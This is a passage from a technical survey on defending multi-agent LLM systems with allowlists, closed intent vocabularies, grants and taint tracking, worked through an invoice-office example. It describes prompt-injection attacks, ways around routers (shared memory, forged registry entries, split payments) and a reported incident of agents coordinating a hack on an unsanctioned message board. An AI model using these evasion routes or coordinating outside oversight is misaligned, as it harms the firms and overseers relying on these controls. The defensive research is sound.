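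SEAgent allows any action that no rule forbids. This makes it easier to set up than a complete list of permissions, but it will allow a harmful action if nobody thought to write a rule against it. Ji and colleagues write that they don't consider their rules exhaustive and expect users to extend them.

### Messages with a closed vocabulary

The experiment that comes nearest to testing a closed intent enum restricts what an outside agent can communicate. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025), a user's assistant arranges travel, housing or insurance by exchanging messages with other companies' agents, which may try to obtain private information or push the user into a bad choice.

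Before the assistant sees a message, a separate model converts it into a fixed set of fields. "About 145 euros a night" becomes a number under `price_per_night`, and a room type must be one of the values on a list. Ordinary code then removes any field or value that isn't permitted. An injection may manipulate the converting model, but the code still limits what reaches the assistant. There is no field for a general message or request, so an appeal to urgency can't be passed on.

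Nobody can list every hotel name in advance, so the code replaces each name with a label such as `hotel_1` and restores the original only in replies to the outside agent. The invoice office could treat suppliers' names the same way.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the system with 864 attacks and four models. With GPT-5, attempts to manipulate the assistant's behavior succeeded 60% of the time without protection and 3% with it. The success rate of attempts to obtain private data fell from 84% to 10%. The quality of the completed tasks stayed the same or improved.

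These figures reflect two defenses, the closed vocabulary and a step that makes the user's data less specific before the assistant receives it, for example by turning a home address into "the Paris area". That step probably explains much of the improvement in privacy. The closed vocabulary is the more obvious reason for the drop in manipulation, although an outside agent could still give a false price. The vocabulary describes facts about an offer, whereas an intent enum names requests that another agent may carry out. The experiment therefore supports the argument for removing free text from messages, but it doesn't measure how much protection comes from limiting the available requests.

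Kachuee and colleagues tested FIDES, the information-flow system mentioned earlier, for comparison. In their version, the model that plans the work receives output from tools and other agents as opaque variables, and it can read only true-or-false answers and choices from a fixed set. With GPT-5.6 Terra, this version reduced attack success on two of the multi-agent collections, from 24.0% to 1.2% on ACIArena and from 23.1% to 0% on AgentLeak, without a clear loss of legitimate work. Both results are better than MAS-Guard's.

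FIDES performed poorly elsewhere. In Agent Security Bench, one of the single-agent collections, attack success fell only from 44.6% to 39.3%. Some of its attacks add a malicious instruction to the user's own request, which FIDES doesn't hide. TAMAS attacks succeeded slightly more often with FIDES than without protection, though the difference is within the margin of error. In a collection of factual questions, FIDES stopped every attack, but the share of harmless questions answered correctly fell from 81% to 49% because the planner couldn't read the retrieved documents that contained the answers.

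### Attackers who stay within their permissions

An attacker who knows the permitted actions can look for a harmful one among them. Ji and colleagues demonstrate this against CaMeL, a system in which one model decides the order of tool calls before any model reads untrusted text. A homeowner asks CaMeL to give house access to their daughter, whose ID is in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and then grant access. The attacker adds text to the message that replaces her ID with another, so CaMeL follows the approved plan with one wrong argument and gives the attacker access.

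*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) includes such an attacker in its tests. The system gives each agent a grant that names a purpose, the kinds of data the agent may handle, the operations it may perform and the places it may send data. An agent can pass on all or part of its permissions but cannot add to them. Canceling a task also cancels every grant that derives from it. Code outside the models checks each operation against the grant.

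Researchers tested DelegateGuard on 45 attacked tasks that they built from five office workflows, such as summarizing a contract or arranging a meeting. One freely available model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the tasks and another did so in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked every one. In longer conversations, it reduced the measured rate of leakage from 0.844 to 0.20, and the agents still completed all their tasks.

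Tran-Truong and colleagues also compare their system with static allowlists and report advantages in two kinds of case. In the first, an agent tries to act after the user has canceled the task, and a static list still permits the action. In the second, a permitted tool is about to handle data that the current task shouldn't use, which a list that names only the tool can't detect. The invoice office's one-invoice sessions could cover both cases if the router ends their permissions when the job ends.

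Better lists would not let DelegateGuard stop every leak. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if an outsider can observe a permitted destination, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of messages can prevent leaks through it. In the invoice office, a supplier sees the remittance advice, so an attacker working with that supplier could see information leaked through permitted messages, as described earlier. Stopping such a leak requires checking what the messages contain or how many an agent sends.

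### Security gained and work lost

The studies measure different attacks on different systems, so their figures don't form a ranking. They do suggest how much legitimate work a restriction can cost:

| Study | Restriction tested | Attack success, before and after | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safin and colleagues | List of permitted actions and data | 100% → 0% | Blocked no safe tasks in the main attack |
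| Kachuee and colleagues, MAS-Guard | Routes, formats, capabilities and subjects, plus detectors | 27.1% → 4.8% | Task success 50.0% → 48.4% |
| Kachuee and colleagues, FIDES | Hidden text and fixed types | 27.1% → 8.2% | Task success 50.0% → 43.3% |
| Ji and colleagues | Rules about the path of information | 39% → 0% on AgentDojo | Blocked 0% to 5% of tasks in a separate test |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | Closed vocabulary and less specific personal data | 60% → 3% for manipulation | No loss |
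| Tran-Truong and colleagues | Grants that agents can only narrow | Leakage 0.844 → 0.20 | Agents completed all tasks |

The last column mixes several measures. Kachuee and colleagues count success only on tasks without an attack, so their figures don't measure whether an agent can finish its work after MAS-Guard has blocked something. In one of their examples, MAS-Guard rejects a request because it contains an injected instruction, which stops the attack but also leaves the user's legitimate research task undone.

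Ji and colleagues found two wrongly blocked tasks in a test with single agents, both because they had labeled Wikipedia as unfiltered. In another test, with groups of agents that plan travel and handle mortgages, SEAgent matched or exceeded the unprotected system's overall success. But they had switched off the rules for that test, so it can't show whether the rules reduce success. The improvement probably comes from how SEAgent selects which earlier information each agent receives.

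*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) found a clearer loss. It tested a system that limits the permissions one agent passes to another and checks each request against what the agents have already done. Across 949 combinations of a task and an injection from AgentDojo, the agents' task success was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 points lower in another. The system checks authorization, so these figures don't measure the effect of a target allowlist, but they suggest that permission checks can reduce task success.

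The checks add little time. Muruaga measured 0.24 milliseconds or less for 99% of authorization checks, and SEAgent's rules averaged three to six milliseconds in the travel and mortgage tests. A language model usually takes seconds to respond, so looking up a few names in a table adds no noticeable delay.

Restrictions seem to hurt performance most when a job depends on ordinary language. FIDES failed many of the factual questions for this reason, and type restrictions had a similar effect on the bug-fixing agent. Travel offers fit into fixed fields much more easily, as would most of the invoice office's messages.

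The losses also depend on how well the designers know the work in advance. Safin and colleagues' hand-written list matched all 60 of their tasks. Kachuee and colleagues had a model write charters from each benchmark's documentation and sample tasks, and Abdelnabi and colleagues derived their vocabulary from examples of harmless conversations. All three sets of restrictions suited the legitimate tasks in their tests, so the results provide little evidence about requests that nobody anticipated. A firm can measure the losses for its own agents before it blocks anything. MAS-Guard, for example, has a shadow mode that records each decision but lets the message through, so a developer can count how many legitimate handoffs the lists would have refused.

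## What harm remains possible within or around the lists?

A router that refuses every unlisted handoff can still deliver a harmful one, because a compromised agent can misuse the requests it allows. An attacker may also bypass the router or take it over. Engineers have restricted ordinary programs in a similar way for about twenty years, and researchers have worked out which attacks still work.

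### A precedent in ordinary software

Programs jump from one part of their code to another, and an attacker who corrupts a program's memory may be able to redirect a jump. In *Control-Flow Integrity*, Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005) proposed mapping the permitted jumps in advance and adding checks that block all others. They assumed that the attacker fully controlled the program's data, and the checks still prevented most of the attacks they examined. But they warned that an attack that uses only permitted jumps would get through.

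In *Data-Oriented Programming* (2016), Hu, Shinde and colleagues carried out such attacks by changing only data, so every jump still followed a permitted path. Eight of the nine real programs they studied contained the building blocks for arbitrary computation. In working demonstrations, they extracted a file server's private encryption key and turned the server into a bot that took commands over the network. A 2021 survey, *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks*, still described these threats as inadequately addressed.

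A target allowlist resembles a map of the jumps a program is permitted to make. An attacker who can't reach a new target can still change what is sent to a permitted one, so developers who adopt allowlists should expect attacks to shift to the payloads.

The comparison with control-flow integrity fails in other respects, which make a target allowlist by itself the weaker defense. The data attacks depend on memory errors, which engineers know how to prevent, although one system that does so more than doubles a program's running time. Nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely. Hu and colleagues also had to assemble their computations from many tiny operations, whereas a free-text payload can give an agent a whole new task in one message.

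A closed intent enum helps the defender by limiting how much there is to review. The invoice office permits only seven combinations of sender, target and intent, whereas Hu and colleagues found 7,518 usable code fragments in their nine programs, far too many to review by hand.

### A permitted request for the wrong purpose

The router can't verify whether a request is justified. A compromised coordinator can send `queue_payment` for goods that never arrived, and the handoff passes every check.

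In Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, researchers at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems, demonstrated this kind of misuse on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building and running agents. They got the agents in a sample application to disclose their instructions and tool descriptions, and got one agent, whose job included opening tickets, to open a fraudulent refund ticket. They found no flaw in Bedrock itself. Its built-in guardrail against prompt attacks was off during these tests, and it stopped all of the attacks when turned on.

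This kind of guardrail may miss other attacks, so the program that pays refunds should also check that the customer paid the amount being refunded. This kind of check, called resource authorization, stopped a compromised reviewer's approvals in the experiment by Safin and colleagues. The office's payment program, which already checks that an invoice is approved and unpaid, could also require a purchase order and a record of delivery, which help only if the agents can't write them.

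Short requests also leave out their purpose. Suppose an employee asks the office to pay this week's invoices from one supplier. The payments agent receives only `queue_payment` and an invoice number, which don't show whether the invoice is one of them. *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, recommends sending the original request's limits along with it, so that the program that carries out the action can check it against them. The paper is a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, which hasn't endorsed it. In this example, the payment program would receive the supplier's identifier and the dates either directly from the system where the employee made the request or in a signed form that the agents couldn't alter.

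### Harmful content in a permitted payload

Sometimes an agent needs information from a message that also contains a malicious instruction. Refusing the whole message stops the attack but may leave the agent unable to do its job. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in a system where a planning agent sends information to a coding agent. The attacker adds an instruction to the planner's message so that the finished program will do something unauthorized, such as send its result to an outside address.

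The defense first lists what the program may do, based on the user's task, the platform's own records and a security policy. The planner's message can't add to this list. The coding agent, which can see the message, then writes a program, and a checker outside the model compares the program's effects with the list. If the checker finds an unauthorized effect, the system discards the message, the rejected program and anything it has recorded as derived from them. It keeps only the facts from the message that match the platform's records, in the records' wording. The coding agent tries again with these facts in place of the message, and the checker applies the same list.

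In the most relevant test, the user's task omitted a detail that the coding agent needed, such as part of an interface specification, and the planner's message supplied it. The table gives the share of 200 attacked tasks that ended with a correct program and no unauthorized effect:

| Coding model | One sender: message dropped | One sender: facts rebuilt | Several senders: message dropped | Several senders: facts rebuilt |
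|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.5% | 63.0% | 44.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.0% | 55.0% | 46.5% | 54.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.5% | 20.5% | 28.5% | 30.5% |

In these tests, rebuilding the facts always did better than dropping the message, by 2 to 44.5 percentage points, and no attack succeeded. On ordinary programming tasks, which the coding agent could solve without the planner, rebuilding had no such advantage. With the two Qwen models, it did two to three points worse than starting again from the user's task.

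Xu and colleagues also tried letting the model correct its program with the malicious message and the rejected program still in its context. On the ordinary tasks, this succeeded less than 9% of the time with every model. Developers should therefore be careful about returning a router's refused handoff to the same session for another try, because the session still contains the text that caused the problem.

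All three models are small, and stronger ones might cope better with a contaminated message. In tests of complete agents on AgentDojo, the defense reduced successful attacks from 2,239 of 2,240 to none. It also raised the number of harmless tasks completed from 9 of 120 to 88. A security check alone should not improve harmless work that much, so the unprotected agents were probably a poor baseline.

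The main limitation is that the platform's records always contained the missing detail. When they do, a developer can often have the router or the receiving program look it up, as the office does with payment amounts. The method can't recover information that is new to the company. If a supplier really has changed banks, the new account number is in the email but not in the company's records, so somebody has to confirm it by calling the supplier on a number the company already had.

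### Permitted steps that do harm together

Checking handoffs one at a time misses harm that comes from their combination. Jing and colleagues report the same problem with tool calls, each of which may look harmless although the series is unsafe. In the office, a compromised coordinator could use `propose_change` to replace a supplier's bank account and later use `queue_payment` for a genuine invoice from that supplier. If the change took effect, the money would go to the attacker, but the payment would pass every check on the invoice because the company does owe that amount.

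Leaving out a step can do as much damage. The coordinator is supposed to have the ledger checker compare each invoice with the accounts before it requests payment. If it skips the comparison, `queue_payment` still looks normal by itself. Jiang and colleagues distinguish a broken rule from a required check that never took place, and note that detecting each takes different evidence. A log of refused handoffs would not reveal the skipped comparison, because the coordinator never requested it.

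The router can catch both problems if it keeps a record of earlier steps. It could accept `queue_payment` only after the ledger checker has returned `matches` for that invoice, and hold any payment to a supplier whose bank details have changed in the past two weeks. The first rule needs only the current session's record, but the second needs a record attached to the supplier, because the office opens a new session for each invoice and the bank details may have changed in a different one.

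Spending limits raise the same issue. If payments under €5,000 need no approval, an attacker could obtain €49,000 by submitting ten invoices for €4,900 each in separate sessions, and each session would contain a single ordinary payment. A daily limit for each supplier would stop most of this, unless the attacker could register many suppliers.

A list of forbidden sequences soon becomes unmanageable, because the seven permitted combinations form 49 ordered pairs and 16,807 sequences of five. It is easier to write down the normal order of a job and refuse anything else. This works for invoices, which nearly always go through the same steps, but not for research or programming, where each step depends on what the previous one found.

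### Routes that the router cannot see

Agents can influence one another without a handoff. One agent may write to a shared file, memory or database that another later reads. Jing and colleagues consider shared memory high-risk because an attacker can plant text there and exploit it later, and they add that the damage is much harder to undo than in a single-agent system. Agents can also create their own channels. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents used a shared, unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face.

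Such routes can undo the limits an allowlist seems to set. If all six of the office's agents could read and write one shared folder, each could influence every other, and the diagram of possible influence would again have 30 arrows.

An outside service can have a similar effect. Suppose the mail agent can write to any address, including the inbox where the company receives invoices. The reader opens whatever arrives there, so an email from the mail agent amounts to an arrow from mail back to the reader. The reader, coordinator, payments and mail agents then form a loop, and each can reach every other agent in the office. The six reachable sets now add up to 20 pairs of agents, compared with 10 under the per-source list. The office can close this route by having the mail program refuse to send to the company's own addresses.

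To find such routes, a developer can add every shared file, memory and outside service to the diagram, with arrows from each agent that can write to it and to each agent that reads it. Restricting write access removes many of these arrows. Blocking network connections that the agents don't need removes others, and can stop the agents from setting up a message board elsewhere.

The same precaution applies to tools. Jiang and colleagues point out that a check at a single gateway fails if an agent can reach a tool's server directly, so they recommend repeating the check at the program that performs the action.

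### A compromised router or registry

The router controls every handoff, so an attacker who can change its rules can permit any of them. The router also depends on a registry, which matches each agent's name to its network address. An attacker who can edit the registry can point `ledger_checker` to their own program, which answers `matches` for every invoice. The log would look normal because the router would still be delivering a permitted request to a permitted name.

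Control-flow integrity has a similar weakness. Some versions keep their map of permitted jumps in memory that the program can't ordinarily change. In their third demonstration, Hu and colleagues bypassed this protection by corrupting data alone to change the memory's permissions. In an agent system, therefore, no agent should be able to edit the rules or the registry, even indirectly through a general file-writing tool.

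Descriptions in a registry can cause trouble even when the addresses are correct. Jing and colleagues report that tool descriptions can bias which tool a model chooses before it has used any of them. A router that compares names with a list ignores descriptions, but the coordinator may read them when choosing among permitted targets. A false description could therefore divert work to the wrong permitted agent, though not to an unlisted one.

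Encrypting the connections between agents doesn't protect against a compromised router, which has to decrypt each handoff to check it and can alter it before passing it on. Jiang and colleagues recommend protection that stays attached to the request, such as a signature from the system that created it. Each program along the way may narrow what the request permits but never widen it, and the program that acts on the request checks the result again.

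In the office, the system that records an employee's approval could sign the invoice number and the amount. The payment program would verify the signature with a key that the router can't change. A compromised router could then delay or drop payments but couldn't forge an approval. This separation disappears if the same administrator password controls all three systems.

### Following data by its origin

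Most of these gaps involve data that becomes more trusted as it moves through the system. Taint tracking addresses this by labeling data by its origin and carrying the label through each later step. When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result gets their most restrictive label. FIDES and SEAgent, discussed in the previous section, use forms of this method.

In the office, the system would label everything in an email "outside". The amount and account number that the reader extracts would keep that label when they passed to the coordinator and into any proposed change to the supplier's record. The payment program could accept an invoice number labeled "outside", but require the amount and bank account to carry the company's own label. The program would then reject a false account number that passed every format check, even if it had been in the supplier's record for a month.

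Labels easily get lost in handoffs. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents and protected each one with CaMeL, which fixes an agent's plan in advance. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database, and the last agent also emailed the details to an outside address.

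The first two agents had followed their plans exactly. But the coordinator put the database text into its message to the last agent, which treated the whole message as an instruction from its user. A target allowlist would have permitted this handoff, because the coordinator needed the last agent to send the summary.

Their solution sends instructions and labeled untrusted values through separate channels. The model that plans the receiving agent's actions reads only the instructions. In their extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and 0.0% when the labels were also carried across handoffs. The benchmark shows almost no extra benefit from carrying the labels. The constructed attack is stronger evidence for carrying them, as is a theoretical result that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent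 separately can't guarantee the safety of a group that receives untrusted data. The solution prevented some legitimate work, though less with more capable models.

Labels are also harder to maintain inside a language model than in ordinary software. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that older tools follow exact values through a computer's memory, whereas a model may paraphrase an untrusted text or let it influence a later decision without copying any of it. The paper's tool reconstructs this influence from records afterward, so it can help investigators but can't block an action in progress. A system that has to decide immediately can cautiously label everything a model writes after reading untrusted text.

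That caution leads to label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until the system blocks much of its legitimate work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep without language models. They generated random jobs of 20 tool calls, labeled some of the calls "sensitive", and counted how many calls introduced the label or ran under it. Once an agent received a label, nothing could remove it.

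Labels spread further when the agents had fewer direct links. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, about five percentage points more of the calls were labeled when the agents were arranged around a central coordinator than when every agent was linked to every other. The coordinator picked up labels from the messages it relayed and passed them on. Across nine arrangements, the share of possible links present correlated with the loss at −0.96.

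Target allowlists and taint tracking therefore conflict. An allowlist contains a compromised agent by removing direct links, but the resulting detours spread the labels. The invoice office, with its central coordinator, has the arrangement that did worst in those figures. It avoids part of the problem by opening a new session for each invoice, so that each job starts without old labels, provided that the agents keep no memory between sessions. Gregory and colleagues also found that concentrating sensitive tools in a few agents can reduce the spread, but they conclude that no arrangement prevents it completely and that systems need a safe way to remove labels.

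A closed enum limits a value to a fixed list, so the value can't contain an instruction. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that reads untrusted material in temporary branches and returns only results of a fixed form. It cautions that a malicious branch can still choose a permitted value that is false. A fixed form is enough reason to let a model read a value, but not to let a program act on it as fact. In the office, a match with the purchase order and delivery record could justify removing the "outside" label from an invoice's amount. A new bank account should keep the label until a person has confirmed it.

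## What happens to legitimate requests the lists do not cover?

Suppose a supplier emails the invoice office to withdraw invoice INV-004211, which it sent by mistake. The reader can make only one kind of request, `invoice_received`, so it cannot report the withdrawal.

If the reader writes `invoice_withdrawn` anyway, the router rejects it. If the router also alerts an employee, the employee cancels the invoice and the office loses a few minutes. But if it drops the request silently, nobody learns of the withdrawal and the original invoice continues towards payment.

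The reader may instead assign the email the closest available intent. Although the email withdraws an invoice, it names the supplier, the invoice and the amount, so the reader sends `invoice_received`. The ledger checker finds a match because the supplier did issue that invoice, and the coordinator requests payment. If an employee had already approved the invoice, the payment program finds nothing wrong, and the office pays the withdrawn invoice.

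This last outcome, forced misclassification, can be the worst because the system does something nobody asked for and the log shows only successful steps. But an unnecessary `read_record` does no harm, whereas silently dropping a supplier's warning that criminals have taken over its email account could be expensive. A check for duplicate invoice numbers would also have caught the withdrawal, but a developer has to think of such a check for each kind of mistake.

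### Requests that disappear

It is easy to accidentally build a system that drops requests silently. Anthropic's `orchestrate.py`, for example, skips a refused handoff without notifying anyone. A sender that expects an answer may wait for one that never comes. AWS warns that two agents can wait for each other indefinitely while every individual operation looks healthy. It recommends a time limit after which the system automatically reassigns the task or notifies a person.

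Average figures can hide the losses. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) tested ways of distributing 351 requests among four agents that help run computer systems. A keyword method scored well overall because 289 requests were for the same kind of job, and almost all of those began with "map". But many database queries began with "Show me", and the keyword rules sent these to the agent that draws charts or to no agent at all. A language model routed most of these queries correctly. A combined method, which used the model only when no keyword matched, still made the mistakes caused by wrong matches. Developers should therefore count losses separately for each kind of request.

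If the router returns "unknown intent" and lists the permitted intents, the sending model may retry with the closest name on the list. The request is then misclassified instead of visibly refused. It is safer to send the case to a person after the first refusal.

### Models that have to choose from the list

A model that can only output names from a list will get every uncovered request wrong, however capable it is. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) demonstrates this by dividing 150 intents between two imaginary apps. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that assigns each request to a category, on the first app's 75 intents. It classified 96.8% of that app's requests correctly and 0% of the other's, because it could not output the other app's labels.

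Constrained decoding puts a language model in the same position unless the schema has a value for "none of these". Even then, the model has to recognize when to use it.

Researchers have studied this problem in chatbots for years as out-of-scope detection. Their tests use requests from people, so they apply to handoffs between agents only by analogy. A developer can give an agent its list of intents, so agents should make fewer unsupported requests than people, who often don't know what a chatbot can do. But an agent that receives a wrong request may carry it out, while a person who gets an irrelevant answer usually notices and tries again.

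The best-known test is CLINC150, a dataset introduced in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran et al., 2019). It contains 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, from transferring money to asking for a joke, and 1,200 requests that fit none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". The uncovered requests resemble the covered ones in style, which makes them realistic and hard to detect.

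Larson and colleagues measured how many covered requests a classifier assigned to the right intent and how many uncovered ones it recognized as uncovered. They cared more about missing an uncovered request than about wrongly rejecting a covered one, because a missed request gets a completely wrong response, while a rejection only prompts the user to try again. Rodrigues and Vas repeated the test with a newer classifier and with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, which received the list of intents and permission to answer "out of scope":

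| System | Uncovered examples in training | Covered requests classified correctly | Uncovered requests recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2019) | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT (2019) | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| RoBERTa (2026) | 250 | 96.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2026) | None | 89.2% | 85.6% |

BERT and RoBERTa are small language models that a developer trains on labeled examples. The best system in 2019, built with the chatbot toolkit Rasa, recognized 66% of the requests the list did not cover.

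On this dataset, the gap between the two measures has shrunk from 57 percentage points to less than four. About eight points of that reduction come from Claude doing worse on covered requests. The published scores imply that Claude rejected about 160 of the 4,500 covered requests as out of scope, while RoBERTa rejected about ten. Claude still gave one in seven uncovered requests an intent that didn't fit. The dataset has been public since 2019, so Claude may have seen parts of it in training.

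The gap remains wide in messier conversations. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) tested three open models on dialogues from television shows and on conversations between visitors and a hospital's receptionist robot. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many uncovered requests a model finds with how many of the requests it flags are in fact uncovered. The best language model working alone scored 38.7 on the television dialogues and 35.9 on the hospital ones. People scored only 62.8 on the television dialogues, so much of the difficulty comes from the material. The three models are also well behind current ones.

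### Do longer lists make it harder?

Castillo-López and colleagues suspect that a longer list of intents makes it harder for language models to spot requests the list does not cover. In one experiment, BERT first removed the unlikely intents from the list. This raised the score of DeepSeek-R1, one of three models, from 33.3 to 45.0 on the hospital conversations but only from 28.5 to 29.5 on the television dialogues.

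Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) report a more consistent pattern in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*. They hid some of a dataset's intents from the classifiers and treated requests with those intents as uncovered. As the share of known intents rose, every method's F1 score on uncovered requests fell. Part of this decline may come from the measure, because hiding fewer intents leaves fewer uncovered requests in the test, so the same rate of false alarms lowers the score more. Their own method first decides whether a request matches any intent on the list, and only then which one.

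How closely the listed options resemble the request probably matters more than how many there are. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models on identifying what was in a picture, with "none of the above" as an added option. When the right answer was missing and the other choices came from unrelated subjects, the models chose "none of the above" almost every time. When the choices were similar, they often picked a wrong one. The added option also lowered accuracy when the right answer was available. One model's accuracy on a bird test fell from 61.4% to 55.7% because it sometimes chose "none of the above" unnecessarily.

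Clear instructions reduce forced choices but don't eliminate them. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct answer from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. They told nine models to abstain if no option was valid and that they would lose a point for a wrong choice. The models still chose a wrong option between 9.9% and 52.2% of the time, with GPT-5 at 11.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 20.7%. Lack of knowledge explains little of this. On questions GPT-5 had answered correctly in every earlier run, it still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time after the right one was removed.

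Changing the size of the penalty made almost no difference, but stating outright that there might be no valid option greatly reduced forced choices. Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate fell from 31.2% to 9.1% on questions it had reliably solved. A developer who adds `none_of_these` to an enum should therefore also explain in the prompt when to use it.

### When the data fit the wrong request

Tests of tool use are closer to handoffs, because the model must choose an action and fill in its arguments. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every available tool was irrelevant, leading models declined to use one only 80.2% of the time on average.

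Models are much more likely to call the wrong tool when the details in a request fit that tool's fields. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants a refund from a model whose only tool transfers money. They built 5,050 tests in which the tool did the wrong job but the details in the request fitted its fields exactly. In one, a user asks whether a game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the tool checks Nintendo games by title and region. Five small open models called the wrong tool in 10.5% to 41.9% of these tests, compared with at most 0.16% when the researchers paired requests with tools at random. With four more matching fields, the rate reached 90.4% for one model. Letting two of the models reason before answering reduced their errors on a smaller sample, but only to about 30%.

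When a closed enum lacks the right intent, a model can easily choose a wrong one because the intents take short, similar arguments by design. Queuing, holding, disputing and canceling a payment all need just an invoice number. If the coordinator has only `queue_payment`, a request to dispute INV-004211 still supplies a valid argument for it. Restricting the arguments this way keeps out an attacker's sentences, but it also removes details that might have shown the model it was choosing the wrong intent.

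Liu and colleagues found that one model's errors fell from 53.4% to 23.2% when they replaced one of a tool's required fields with another that couldn't be filled from the request. The office could do the same by requiring a due date with `invoice_received`, since a withdrawal wouldn't normally include one. But a model may invent the missing value. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) examined a sample of failures in which the model should have declined. The model had called the function closest in topic and filled in arguments that weren't in the request. A required field therefore helps most when a program can check its value against the email or the company's records.

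Software around the model can force a choice too. *AgentGate* (Cheng, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses small language models to decide which agent should handle a request. The model can call one agent, plan a job for several, answer directly or escalate, and Cheng and colleagues warn against forcing every request into an agent call. Yet when the model names an invalid agent, AgentGate substitutes the candidate whose description best matches the words of the request, and it tries to extract any missing arguments from the text. This lets the system route more requests, but some will go to an agent that can't handle them properly. Where agents move money, the software should refuse the request if the model names an invalid target.

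### Four ways out of the list

The simplest remedy is an intent such as `needs_person`, which stops the job and puts it in an employee's queue. This intent doesn't need free text. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent that can't proceed gives a category, such as `insufficient_evidence` or `authority_boundary`, and the system passes the case to the appropriate person. In the office, the router could attach the original email so the employee doesn't have to rely on a compromised agent's account of it. The employee can still fall for a fraudulent email, but no more easily than before the office had agents.

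A request for clarification works better when the intent exists but the details are ambiguous. CHAP gives the example of a customer who has two active orders and mentions canceling only one. The agent asks a person a question with a fixed set of answers, and a default applies if nobody replies in time. In a payment system the default should be to do nothing, because an attacker could otherwise get a payment through by waiting. If the question goes to the supplier, an attacker posing as the supplier can answer it. Clarification doesn't help if the office's list has no intent for what the supplier wants.

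The office could also send unusual requests to a general agent with few privileges. This agent could read the email, search the company's help pages and draft a reply for an employee to approve. Even if manipulated, it can do little harm as long as it has no access to payments, can't send handoffs and doesn't return text to agents with more power. But most unusual requests in an invoice office involve changing or paying something, so the agent could prepare the work but not finish it.

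An `other` intent with a free-text field that goes straight to the receiving agent reopens the channel that the enum closed, although it covers every request and needs no staff. An attacker who controls the coordinator will choose `other` every time, so six narrow intents give the payments agent no added protection if a seventh carries a 2,000-character note. Free text is acceptable when only a person or a powerless agent reads it.

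### Thirty requests a day

Sending uncovered requests to people takes time. If the office makes 1,000 handoffs a day and its lists cover 97% of them, people handle the other 30. At four minutes each, that takes two hours a day.

Gaps can affect a larger share of whole jobs than of handoffs. If each invoice needs five handoffs, 1,000 handoffs process 200 invoices, and 30 gaps (3% of handoffs) can hold up as many as 30 invoices (15%).

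The estimate of two hours also assumes that the agents recognize every uncovered request and never flag a covered one. The table below applies the error rates from CLINC150 instead. An office with seven permitted combinations may do better than a chatbot with 150 intents, so the figures are only illustrative:

| Recognition of uncovered requests | Requests sent to people | Time per day | Uncovered requests sent under a wrong intent |
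|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 2 hours | 0 |
| As good as Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 4 hours | 4 |
| As good as RoBERTa | 20 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 13 |

At Claude's error rates, more than half of the queue is ordinary requests that the agents flagged by mistake. RoBERTa's queue is the shortest, but only because 13 uncovered requests a day go ahead under the wrong name, so queue length alone is a poor way to judge the system.

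A queue also creates pressure to loosen the lists, because the employees who clear it lose hours every day, while the attacks that the lists prevent are rare and mostly invisible. Suppose that many of the 30 requests concern credit notes, part payments and disputed amounts. A careful developer would write a separate narrow intent for each, with its own arguments and checks. A single `adjust_invoice` intent with a text field called `details` is quicker to write and clears most of the queue in an afternoon. The next unusual request also fits into `details`, so nobody writes another narrow intent. A compromised coordinator can then send any text through that field, as it could before the lists existed. A report that counts only coverage and refusals would still show an improvement, because coverage rises to nearly 100% and refusals almost stop.

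The employees may also start approving requests without reading them properly. AWS recommends separate triggers for passing work to another agent and for passing it to a person. Mixing them either sends people so many routine tasks that they tire and work backs up, or lets high-stakes decisions through automatically. In the office, a failed search for a supplier's record could go to another agent, while a change of bank account should always go to a person.

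The queue also shows which intents are missing. Larson and colleagues suggest using out-of-scope requests to decide what to build next, and CHAP treats a high rate of abstention as a possible sign of missing tools or unclear policies. If 20 of the office's 30 requests are about credit notes, adding one narrow intent for them would cut the daily work to 40 minutes.

### Work that fits a fixed list

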